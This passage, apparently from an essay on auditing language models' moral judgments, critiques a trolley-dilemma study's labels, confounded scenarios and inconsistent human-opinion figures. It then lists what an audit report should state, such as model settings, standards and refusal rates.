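Many people think they owe more to a friend than to a stranger. In the game's figures, from more than 10 million votes, 75% of players would kill a stranger to save their best friend. A model that ignored friendship would therefore be at fault by the human standard. An impartial utilitarian would not favour the friend, at least if the consequences were otherwise the same. The species of an animal can matter even to a utilitarian, because a cat and a lobster may differ in how much they can suffer. Ding and colleagues assume that sentience counts when they criticise the models for weighing it against numbers inconsistently.

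Their familial loyalty prompt makes the label even harder to defend. They included it because "partial obligations to loved ones" often guide real moral choices. Under this prompt, 81% of answers saved a best friend instead of five strangers, compared with 13% under the fairness prompt. They describe the first result as a kinship bias. But a model that favours a friend when told to be loyal, and strangers when told to be fair, is acting as each outlook requires, so the shift is a success if each answer is scored against the outlook named in its prompt.

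The scenarios also don't isolate the cues. The choice between one cat and five lobsters changes species and number together. All the models' choices concern pulling a lever, so the results can't be used to assess the effect of personal force or contact. The prompts required an answer "without evasion", and the researchers disabled safety filters where they could, so the data are weak evidence of when the models would normally decline. The figures for human opinion also need care, because public support for sacrificing oneself is 82% in the text but 38% in the table of votes.

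The study still provides useful evidence that moral instructions change models' answers. If it had named a standard for each cue, it could have reported that models depart from impartiality, or from what most players chose, and readers would have known what the departure meant. By contrast, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* ruled out changes to relationships because they could affect moral judgment.

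### What a report should state

- The model, its version and settings, the dates of testing, and whether the model was judging, advising or acting.
- The full text of every version and wording, including the facts held fixed.
- Each standard by name and version, who defends it or which population it describes, and the effect it allows: zero, a direction or a range.
- When the auditor fixed the standards and predictions, and what access the auditor or developer had to the model before then.
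- For every version, the rates of approval, opposition, uncertainty and refusal, with margins of error and the variation between wordings.
- The score under every registered standard, including the unflattering ones.
- Which effects all the standards would correct in the same direction, and by how much at least.
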